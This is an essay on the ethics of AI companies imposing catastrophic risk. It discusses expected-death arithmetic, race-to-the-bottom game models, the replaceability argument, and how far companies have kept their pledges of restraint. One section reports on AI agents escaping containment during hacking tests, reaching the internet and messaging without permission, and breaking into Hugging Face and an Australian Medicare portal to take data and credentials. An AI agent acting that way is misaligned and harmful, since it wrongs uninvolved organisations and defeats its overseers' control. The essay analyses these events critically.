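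Häggström's argument from the stakes is weaker. The taxi example is persuasive partly because five minutes are worth so little. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the only hospital were across the bridge, a 1 per cent risk might be well worth taking. Developers think AI is more like the hospital. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Häggström accepts that five minutes are insignificant beside the good GPT-5 might do. Larger stakes on both sides don't automatically favour restraint, because the decision depends on how the possible gain compares with the possible loss.

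Even so, the passenger in the hospital case herself gains from the jump, and she has no safer way across. If the bridge will come down again in five minutes and she can survive that long, the driver should wait. The benefits of AI are a strong argument for building it eventually, but they count against a delay only to the extent that people lose something by waiting. Some patients would die before the benefits arrive, so developers are right to mention this loss. Amodei nevertheless thinks that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

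### What 800,000 expected deaths would prove

Suppose that a release has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 800,000. (Häggström uses one in a million, which gives 8,000.) The expected number is an average, and the actual number of deaths would be either zero or 8 billion.

The conclusion that the release is wrong assumes that the probability is more than a guess. Expected deaths would fall to 8,000 if the probability were one in a million, and rise to 80 million if it were one in 100. Häggström himself puts the present risk in double-digit percentages, which many people dispute. The conclusion also assumes that the release adds to the danger, rather than bringing about a catastrophe that would have happened anyway.

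Releasing a model may also save lives. Suppose that releasing it now, rather than after another year of testing, would save a million patients, and that the testing would halve the risk. If the original risk is one in 10,000, waiting would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, fewer than the million lives saved by releasing now. If it is one in 1,000, waiting would prevent 4 million expected deaths, so delay would save more lives. Nobody knows the risk from a frontier model to within a factor of ten, so this calculation can't settle whether to wait.

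Treating expected deaths as the right measure for a single catastrophe is also an assumption. Häggström gives them very serious weight but won't treat them as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange results. If the calculation includes the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in one of philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates, a one in 10,000 risk means a trillion expected deaths. Häggström has come to think there is no need to bring in future generations when people alive now are in danger. One in 10,000 is not a tiny probability in any case, since it is a hundred times Jeb's lifetime risk from falling debris.

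Finally, in the calculation, a cure for one person can offset a risk to another. Hansson would ask whether the people exposed to the risk will get a fair share of the cures.

A company also has to count how often it takes the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, and called this limit his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Even if the risk per release were one in 10,000, the combined risk from a hundred releases would be about 1 per cent, the same as the risk of jumping the bridge. A sensible limit would therefore have to cover the combined risk from every release by every company.

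We can't conclude from the figure of 800,000 alone that the release is wrong, but it is large enough that a company which can't rule out such a risk owes the public an explanation before releasing.

### The duties that remain

Even when it is permissible to impose a risk, the people exposed to it keep some claims. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, hold that whoever imposes a risk should compensate those people, keep them informed, make the activity safer, learn more about its dangers and take the right attitude to them. An AI developer's duties to people outside the company follow fairly directly from these obligations.

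The developer has to test its models, because it can't claim that a risk is small and fairly shared without trying to measure it. Testing requires running the model, which is itself risky, so the developer has to contain the model during tests. It also has to disclose the risks it finds, because people who don't know about them can't protect themselves or object to the bargain.

If something goes wrong, the developer has to tell the victims promptly enough for them to limit the damage. It also has to repair the damage and fix whatever allowed it to happen. It owes compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution, because the developer, not the victims, chose the activity and profits from it.

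### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computer systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the agents' work. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for the Australian case, mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that the Australian government released.

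| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents got in | From 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents had done it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from the prime minister |

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI platform. Amodei observes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, though he fears that more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. Hugging Face still has a complaint. A burglar who reads the files in an office wrongs its owner and leaves her with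 locks to change, even if he takes nothing.

OpenAI's main failure was in containment, and it had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in ways the company had not allowed. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Their ignorance doesn't excuse the company, because it is responsible for whether the people who can stop its tests understand the warnings it has.

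OpenAI did better at reporting. It told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection, though Hugging Face had already discovered the attack on its own and announced it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and promised stricter isolation and monitoring. It also published a long technical report, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

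The Medicare case is almost the reverse. An agent researching public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took non-public data. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records. If so, it breached no patient's privacy, but OpenAI still wronged Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

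After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched back through billions of training and test runs and found this intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the search. The company deserves credit for looking, since a developer that never looked would have found nothing it had to disclose.

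OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the government shares the blame for that delay. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* mocks the message for ending with "Best". The framing matters more than the tone. OpenAI presented the message as notice of a vulnerability in the agency's service, although it went on to say that its own model had used the vulnerability.

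The email may also have been wrong. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. But Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, a Romanian report that relies on Politico, lists credentials among what OpenAI later said the model had retrieved. If that second-hand account is right, the email at first falsely reassured the agency about something it needed to know to protect itself.

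Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. This is a poor excuse. A man whose bath has flooded the flat below should tell his neighbour before he finds out which pipe burst. Kwon seems to accept this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI also said the industry has no clear standard for reporting when models misbehave. That might excuse some uncertainty about which odd training results to publish, but developers don't need an industry standard to know that they should tell an organisation they have been inside its computers.

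OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify victims immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on the search. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had been deeply disappointed by the delay, but Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he later called the company constructive and open. These changes give the apology some substance. OpenAI also owes Services Australia and Hugging Face at least what they had to spend on investigating and securing their systems, and it should pay without being sued.

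Both intrusions happened before OpenAI had released the models responsible, so companies need to consider whether a risk is acceptable well before a product launch.

### Who can accept the risk for everyone?

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends working out who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The directors of an AI company hold all three. Their own exposure gives them some reason to be careful, but they stand to gain wealth and fame from success, unlike most of the people they endanger.

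Requiring every individual's consent would let any one of eight billion people stop AI development. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. By that standard, nobody has consented yet. The standard is demanding, and voters never approved cars this way. But legislators could write traffic laws after seeing the first car accidents, whereas a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no legislators to respond.

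A private company has no authority to accept such a risk on the public's behalf. Its customers can accept some risks for themselves, but not for their neighbours, and its shareholders choose directors to look after the company. Friedman complained that managers who spend company money on good causes are taxing people without having been elected. Managers have even less authority to risk other people's lives. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

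Governments have a better claim than companies to accept risk on the public's behalf, because voters can remove them. But the American government doesn't represent the Australians who own the Medicare portal. In an August survey by JWS Research, reported by The Straits Times, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity. Although a survey isn't a vote, these results make it hard to claim that Australians have silently agreed. Even a government that does agree can't justly impose all the danger on a minority and give it none of the benefit. Its agreement also means little if it relied on a company's word about the size of the danger.

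A company doesn't need everyone's consent to sell a spreadsheet assistant, because product safety law already sets terms on which people share the ordinary risks of new products. But no public body has accepted a risk of extinction on the world's behalf. A developer that thinks it may be imposing one should admit that it is acting without permission, let independent people check its estimates, and hold back when it can't give those it endangers an honest reason to accept the danger. Developers often reply that a rival would impose a greater risk. If that is true, it may be a reason to carry on, but it doesn't mean that the people at risk have agreed.

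## Must a company hold back when its rivals do not?

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) examined an excuse people give for work they admit is harmful. In Glover's example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but he can truthfully say that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. AI companies often say the same about building dangerous models.

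This is the replaceability argument, which claims that holding back achieves nothing because someone else will do the same thing anyway. For an AI company, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the company stops, a rival will build an equally dangerous model at about the same time, so nobody will be any safer.
2. A company has a duty to stop only if stopping would make somebody safer.
3. Therefore, the company has no duty to stop.

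Anthropic relies on a stronger version of the argument, in which the rival is less careful. Stopping would then make people less safe, so the company would have a positive reason to carry on.

### Would a rival fill the gap?

The prediction about rivals is less certain than it sounds, even for individual employees. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, notes that many firms don't have a fixed number of places to fill. The trading firm Jane Street hires everyone who is good enough, so a candidate who turns it down doesn't free a place for anybody else. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once made replaceability one of its key ideas, but Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, explains that it now gives the idea less weight, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when a good candidate refuses it.

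If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would hire many of its researchers, win most of its customers and buy its chips. While chips are scarce, any that a company gives up probably go to a competitor, so rivals might replace most of what Anthropic did. But some of its staff joined because of its reputation for safety and might not work for anyone else. And if the leading companies are a few months apart, closing would have the small benefit of delaying the next dangerous model by a few months.

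The prediction also assumes that rivals would work at the same speed with or without the company. Competitors usually respond to each other.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

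The teams also care who wins. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it had one chance in *n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when *s* = µ/*en*. (If that comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.)

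When µ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With three teams the chance is 67 per cent, and with five it is 80 per cent. No team wants this outcome, since if both teams in the two-team race took full precautions, each would be twice as likely to end up with a successful AI. Less enmity lowers the risk a great deal, and halving it in the two-team race removes the risk. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

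More surprisingly, information usually makes the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own further. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3. Averaged over all possible leads, public information raises the chance of disaster in the two-team race from 50 to 67 per cent.

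Adding teams increases the risk in most versions of the model. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents than against one.

In this model, every team has the same values, and its position in the race determines how many precautions it takes. A company that joins a race to be the careful competitor should therefore expect pressure to become less careful. It may resist if it fears disaster more than the model assumes, but its good intentions at the start are weak evidence that it will. Distrust adds to the pressure. Zarkesh described colleagues at Anthropic who had an incentive to think badly of their rivals, which is very like enmity.

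### Would each company rather stop?

Armstrong and colleagues left out the possibility that teams could watch each other and agree to stop. Whether such an agreement would hold depends on what each company wants once its rival has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather carry on, whereas in an assurance problem it would hold back if it could be sure that the others did.

| What happens | Company's ranking in a prisoner's dilemma | Company's ranking in an assurance problem |
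| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stop | Second | Best |
| Only the rival stops | Best | Second |
| Neither stops | Third | Third |
| Only this company stops | Worst | Worst |

A company in a prisoner's dilemma has a motive to break any agreement to stop, so its main duty is to support penalties that would bind every company, including itself. In an assurance problem, companies could stop without penalties if they trusted each other. Each company therefore owes the others good evidence that it would stop, and it has no excuse for carrying on once the others have stopped.

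The heads of two leading developers have described their position as an assurance problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer this, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

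Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another month's progress would raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the firm will carry on whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would still face the same danger and would lose customers.

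If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk equals the gain. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop. When trust is low, meaning each firm thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. With moderate trust they might race or might stop immediately, and with high trust two sensible firms will almost certainly stop. When trust is moderate, finding out sooner that a rival has stopped can even do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

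These firms count only their own lost profits. A company that also counted everyone else's lives would want to stop much sooner, so a company's duty to stop may begin long before it has a commercial reason to.

The two models reach different conclusions about information because they concern different facts. It can be dangerous for companies to know how close their rivals are, but it usually helps them to know that a rival has stopped. So companies have good reason to show their restraint, and less reason to publicise their progress.

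*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and all the players share the catastrophe. It reaches the bleaker conclusion that they race however large the catastrophe is. If a player is sure that its rival will go ahead, it faces the catastrophe either way, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. This is the replaceability argument in mathematical form, and it fails if the rival might stop.

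*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company that races because it expects its rivals to race is partly responsible when they do. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, made a similar point in TIME in 2023. She imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but one of them thinks he should sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully.

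Outsiders can't easily tell which situation the companies are in. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it would stop if they did, since it gains most when they stop and it doesn't. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks are encouraging, but letting outsiders check whether their companies had stopped would be better evidence.

### Does a careful company make the race safer?

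Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to enter the race. In this invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if a rival leads and 15 per cent if the careful company leads, and the company has a 20 per cent chance of leading if it enters. The risk is 30 per cent if it stays out and (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 30) = 27 per cent if it enters, so it seems that the company should enter.

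But its entry may also speed up the race by attracting investors and putting more competitive pressure on its rivals. If this adds 4 percentage points to the risk, whichever company leads, the total rises to 31 per cent, and the company's entry has made everyone less safe even though it was meant to help.

With these numbers, the company should enter only if it adds less than 3 points of risk by speeding up the race. If it estimates 2 points but the true figure is 4, it will think entry is justified when entering would raise the overall risk by a point. It cannot test its estimate, because nobody can observe what its rivals would have done without it. The 3-point reduction it expects from entering is also uncertain. If the company would bring a 25 per cent risk rather than 15, its entry saves only one point, and it should enter only if it is almost certain that it won't speed up the race.

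The company is poorly placed to judge these figures. It has to estimate how much better it is than its competitors and how much harm its own success does, and it can justify its existence only if the answers are favourable. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and observes that Amodei isn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In the longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

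Employees have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company or seeing its shares lose value, but acknowledged that his incentives might still be distorted. A commenter asked why he was then comfortable taking shares at all.

Anthropic's estimates may still be right, but this is a reason for the company to publish them, have people who own no shares in it check them, and go ahead only if entering still looks good on fairly pessimistic figures. Even safety research belongs in the calculation. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that techniques for making models behave as people want have arguably been crucial to making the models useful, and therefore profitable.

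The calculation changes once the company has entered. Suppose its entry sped up the race and added 4 percentage points to the risk, and the race wouldn't slow down again if it left. The risk would be 34 per cent if it left and 31 per cent if it stayed. So a company that should never have entered may be right to stay, even though it helped create the danger it gives as its reason for staying. It owes the public more than a blameless competitor would, such as using a larger share of its money and influence to slow the race down.

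### What if stopping makes no difference?

Even when the company lowers the total risk to 27 per cent, it has a 3 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe itself. Many philosophers deny that a company can justify this risk simply by pointing out that the alternative was worse.

Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each stealing one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are exactly as hungry as before, but the bandits go home "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) explains Glover's answer, the principle of divisibility. Under this principle, people who together cause a harm are each responsible for a share of it, even if nobody would notice that share by itself, so each bandit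 has still stolen the equivalent of a full lunch.

This is a good reply to a company that says its contribution to the pace of AI is too small to matter. It works better against a company than against most individuals, because there are only a few frontier developers and each contributes a large share. But it doesn't work against the weapons scientist's argument. The villagers have 100 more beans if a bandit stays at home, but the weapons work still gets done without the scientist because another scientist does it.

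Glover also replies to the scientist that small acts can set off spirals, as when a party loses votes because people see it losing votes. He adds that people who refuse to go along with others "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Both replies concern effects that the scientist left out, and they apply only if somebody notices his refusal. People would certainly notice if a leading AI company refused to go on.

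Bernard Williams attacked the idea that only effects matter. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research with more zeal. Williams objected that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do, find it obvious that George should take the job. He thought they ignored George's integrity, meaning the commitments George builds his life around and his special responsibility for his own actions.

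George's position is close to that of a careful AI company. A company has no life to build around its commitments, so that part of the argument applies only to its staff. But it can be specially responsible for its own acts, if it can be responsible for anything. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) considers taking a morally controversial job in order to give the salary away, and treats harm and integrity as separate objections. The objection from harm is the more serious one for a company. George would only be filling an existing post, whereas Anthropic's founders did something more like opening a second weapons laboratory because they didn't trust the first.

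Williams didn't think people should always put their integrity first. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers to release the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But the villagers are begging Jim to accept, whereas nobody has asked the public whether it wants Anthropic to make a similar decision on its behalf.

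People can also share the blame for a wrong by joining in it, whether or not they make a difference. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), uses the example of the bomber crews who destroyed Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that no single crew changed the result, but Kutz holds each crew member accountable because they all knowingly took part in a common project. His reasoning applies easily to the employees and investors of a single company. It applies less well to rival companies, which compete with each other and have no common project. A company that helps a rival release a dangerous model is complicit in the release, but one that merely competes with the rival is probably not.

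Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) offers a useful reply to a company that objects to the burden of acting alone. It asks how much people must do for others when most people do nothing. If everyone gave, a well-off person might have to give a tenth of her income to end poverty. Murphy thinks she still owes that tenth when her neighbours give nothing, but she doesn't have to give half to make up for them.

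Murphy's view concerns duties to help, so a developer may use it to refuse to ruin itself protecting people from its rivals' models, but not to excuse endangering people with its own. If all developers paused together, none would lose ground, but one that pauses alone may lose its customers for good. On Murphy's view, that is more than its fair share of the cost. A company could cite this to justify not pausing, but if its own models endanger people, it is like a driver who says he needn't keep to the speed limit because, when everyone else is speeding, that is more than his fair share.

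A company that has promised to hold back has a further duty to keep that promise. Competition might justify breaking it if keeping it would make the public, whom it was meant to benefit, less safe. But the company would have to show this with evidence that outsiders accept. It could not justify breaking the promise merely by pointing out that its rivals are not holding back.

### The race to the top

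Amodei thinks Anthropic influences what its rivals do as well as competing with them. His "race to the top" has three main parts besides the recruits mentioned earlier. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, shows customers and journalists that careful practices are possible, and shares analyses of risk so that the public can supervise the industry better. Amodei claims this can make the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

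In the invented example, this would lower the 30 per cent risk when a rival leads, which matters a lot because a rival leads four times out of five. Entry with 4 points of acceleration gave a total risk of 31 per cent. If Anthropic's example lowered the risk from rivals by just 2 points, the total would fall to 29.4 per cent, and entering would be worthwhile again. Amodei's argument therefore holds even if the effect on rivals is small, but only if they copy the practices that reduce the danger rather than those that are cheap or popular with recruits.

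Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more power to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. He has a stake in that conclusion, and the record can't show how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that the effect on other companies is real and usually good, but he objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks the "top" it has reached is still badly inadequate and, if so, teaching others to copy it does little to make up for accelerating them. He also cites Amodei's concession in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company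 that isn't in the lead.

This seems the best criticism of the strategy. Suppose that a company never leads, but lowers the risk by 2 points by making its rivals safer and raises it by only 1 point by speeding up the race. The risk falls to 29 per cent, slightly below the 29.4 per cent that resulted from trying to lead. Leading could be safer with different numbers, but to justify it a company has to show that the extra influence lowers the risk by more than the extra speed raises it, not merely that its influence is good.

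### Would it help if one company paused?

AI safety researchers have argued on internet forums about whether a company like Anthropic should exist. Some critics compare advanced AI to a doomsday machine. They say that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not join in with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

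Neither comparison is quite fair. The murderers want Bob dead, while the companies hope that nobody will die. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, but only because he can't ask her for consent, whereas companies and governments could ask humanity. The defenders do have a good point about nuclear weapons, since many people who would like every country to disarm don't think one must disarm alone while its enemies stay armed. But a country with enemies is protecting its own citizens, who can vote on the policy, while the people an AI company puts at risk have no vote on what it does.

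A second dispute is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Supporters imagine Anthropic announcing that it will stop improving its models for three months, put everything into safety research, let outsiders verify this and ask its rivals to join. They expect this to put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. They also point to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking capabilities, and governments took notice.

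Opponents reply that people could see a specific danger with Mythos. A pause over vaguer fears might look like a publicity stunt, especially if the company resumed after three months having achieved little. They also think a company can surprise the world like this only once, so it should wait until more researchers elsewhere share its worries. Meanwhile it would keep its market share and the influence that comes with it.

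Waiting for a better moment to pause is sensible only if the company can describe that moment. Otherwise it can always find a reason to wait a little longer. Amodei at least offers a test, which is whether there is something useful to do with the time. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying. By his test, the case for a pause is much stronger than it was in 2023.

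Three months is also roughly the gap between the leading companies, so by pausing that long Anthropic would risk its lead but probably not its survival. A pause is most likely to work if the companies face an assurance problem and each can see what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would carry on. Nobody knows which would happen, but a company could find out at fairly little risk by pausing briefly, if it said clearly in advance what it hoped its rivals would do.

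### What a company owes while others carry on

A company has a duty to stop if continuing would raise the total risk, whatever its rivals do. It also has a duty not to sell a model that would guide people through making a biological weapon, even if a competitor is about to sell one. If someone used that guidance to kill people, the company would have helped kill them, and it is no defence that another company would have helped instead. The case is harder when a company lowers the total risk but imposes a serious risk of its own. A consequentialist may accept this, but not someone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to reduce total risk.

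The duty to stop if all the others stop is much easier to establish, because the replaceability argument no longer applies. A company that still refused would have to argue that the benefits of going faster justify the danger. thezvi reasonably asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. At Davos Amodei preferred stopping together to racing, but in November he called a pause undesirable partly because of the benefits of AI, and that reason would apply even if every company and country joined.

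A leading developer almost certainly has a duty to seek agreement with its rivals and to tell them it is willing to hold back if they do. Talking would set it back much less than stopping, and in an assurance problem the other companies may be waiting to hear this. After Amodei called for pacing in September, Sam Altman said that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies may need governments' help to go further, since competition law can forbid rivals to coordinate, as a later section explains.

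The conclusion that a company has no duty at all assumes that nothing it does or says could affect its rivals, and that only effects matter. The first assumption might be true of a small start-up years behind the frontier, at least as far as the pace of AI is concerned. It is implausible for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which watch each other closely and acknowledge doing so.

Rivals can act on a company's offer to slow down only if the offer is specific. If a company says "We would slow down if everyone else did", competitors can't tell whether "everyone" includes Chinese developers, whether slowing down means training smaller models or releasing them later, or how anyone would verify it. A company that means it should name the rivals whose agreement it needs, say what it would stop doing and for how long, and let outsiders check that it has stopped.

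## Have AI companies kept their promises of restraint?

Few of AI companies' promises are that specific. Companies have withdrawn some before having to act on them, and worded others so loosely that nobody can say what would count as breaking them. But companies have also held back several times without promising to, and in 2026 Anthropic kept one promise at considerable cost, losing business to its rivals.

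### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It feared that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

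OpenAI's promise is conditional, meaning that it binds the company only if a stated condition holds. It applies when a rival is behaving well and is ahead, while most conditional promises in the industry excuse a company when its rivals behave badly. If every developer had made the same promise as OpenAI and meant it, there would be much less reason to race, because a careful company that fell behind could join the leader instead of cutting corners to catch up.

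The obvious candidate for OpenAI's help is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety. OpenAI has never publicly said that Anthropic or anyone else meets the condition, and it doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the clause. Outsiders can't show that OpenAI has broken its promise, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values, what counts as AGI and how close a rival is to building it.

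The clause is therefore too vague to break, but that doesn't excuse ignoring it. A man who promises to drive his neighbour to hospital when she goes into labour should at least keep his phone on. OpenAI could have shown that it was still checking by publishing a yearly estimate of how close its rivals were and whether any of them qualified under the clause.

### The pledge in Anthropic's first policy

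Anthropic's promise was easier to test. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a system borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause training if its models outgrew the safeguards for their level. The October 2024 version changed many details but, according to Anthropic's change log, kept the pledge. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in the techtrenches.dev newsletter, which is usually hostile to AI companies, calls this pledge the policy's only brake because everything else in it described process.

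The pledge stayed in place for more than two years, but Anthropic could change the safeguards that the pledge referred to. The company originally promised to define its tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic reasonably argued that amateurs were more likely to get help with a biological weapon by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one, and that only a few employees could steal one anyway. But because Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, outsiders can't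 tell whether it would have met the original.

Anthropic recorded both changes in public change logs, which few people read. Some supporters had lost patience before Anthropic dropped the pledge. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of an essay accusing Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly walking back safety commitments. Some of the complaints concerned impressions the leaders had given early investors and staff, which are hard to judge because there is often no agreed text.

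### Separating plans from recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge with a two-column table of safeguards. One column lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and the other lists recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its plans and its lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

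The two columns are similar on the risk of amateurs making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections, and expects to meet the industry standard. This is a real unilateral commitment, and outsiders can partly check it by trying to get past the safeguards on a public model.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ widely from its plans for itself when a model could do the work of its own researchers. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even the best-funded states can't steal it, that no insider (including the chief executive) can misuse it to cause a catastrophe, and that it has no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its important development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and published reports. Anthropic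 could do all of this and a foreign intelligence service might still be able to steal the model. Its old pledge would have required a pause in that case, but its new plans don't.

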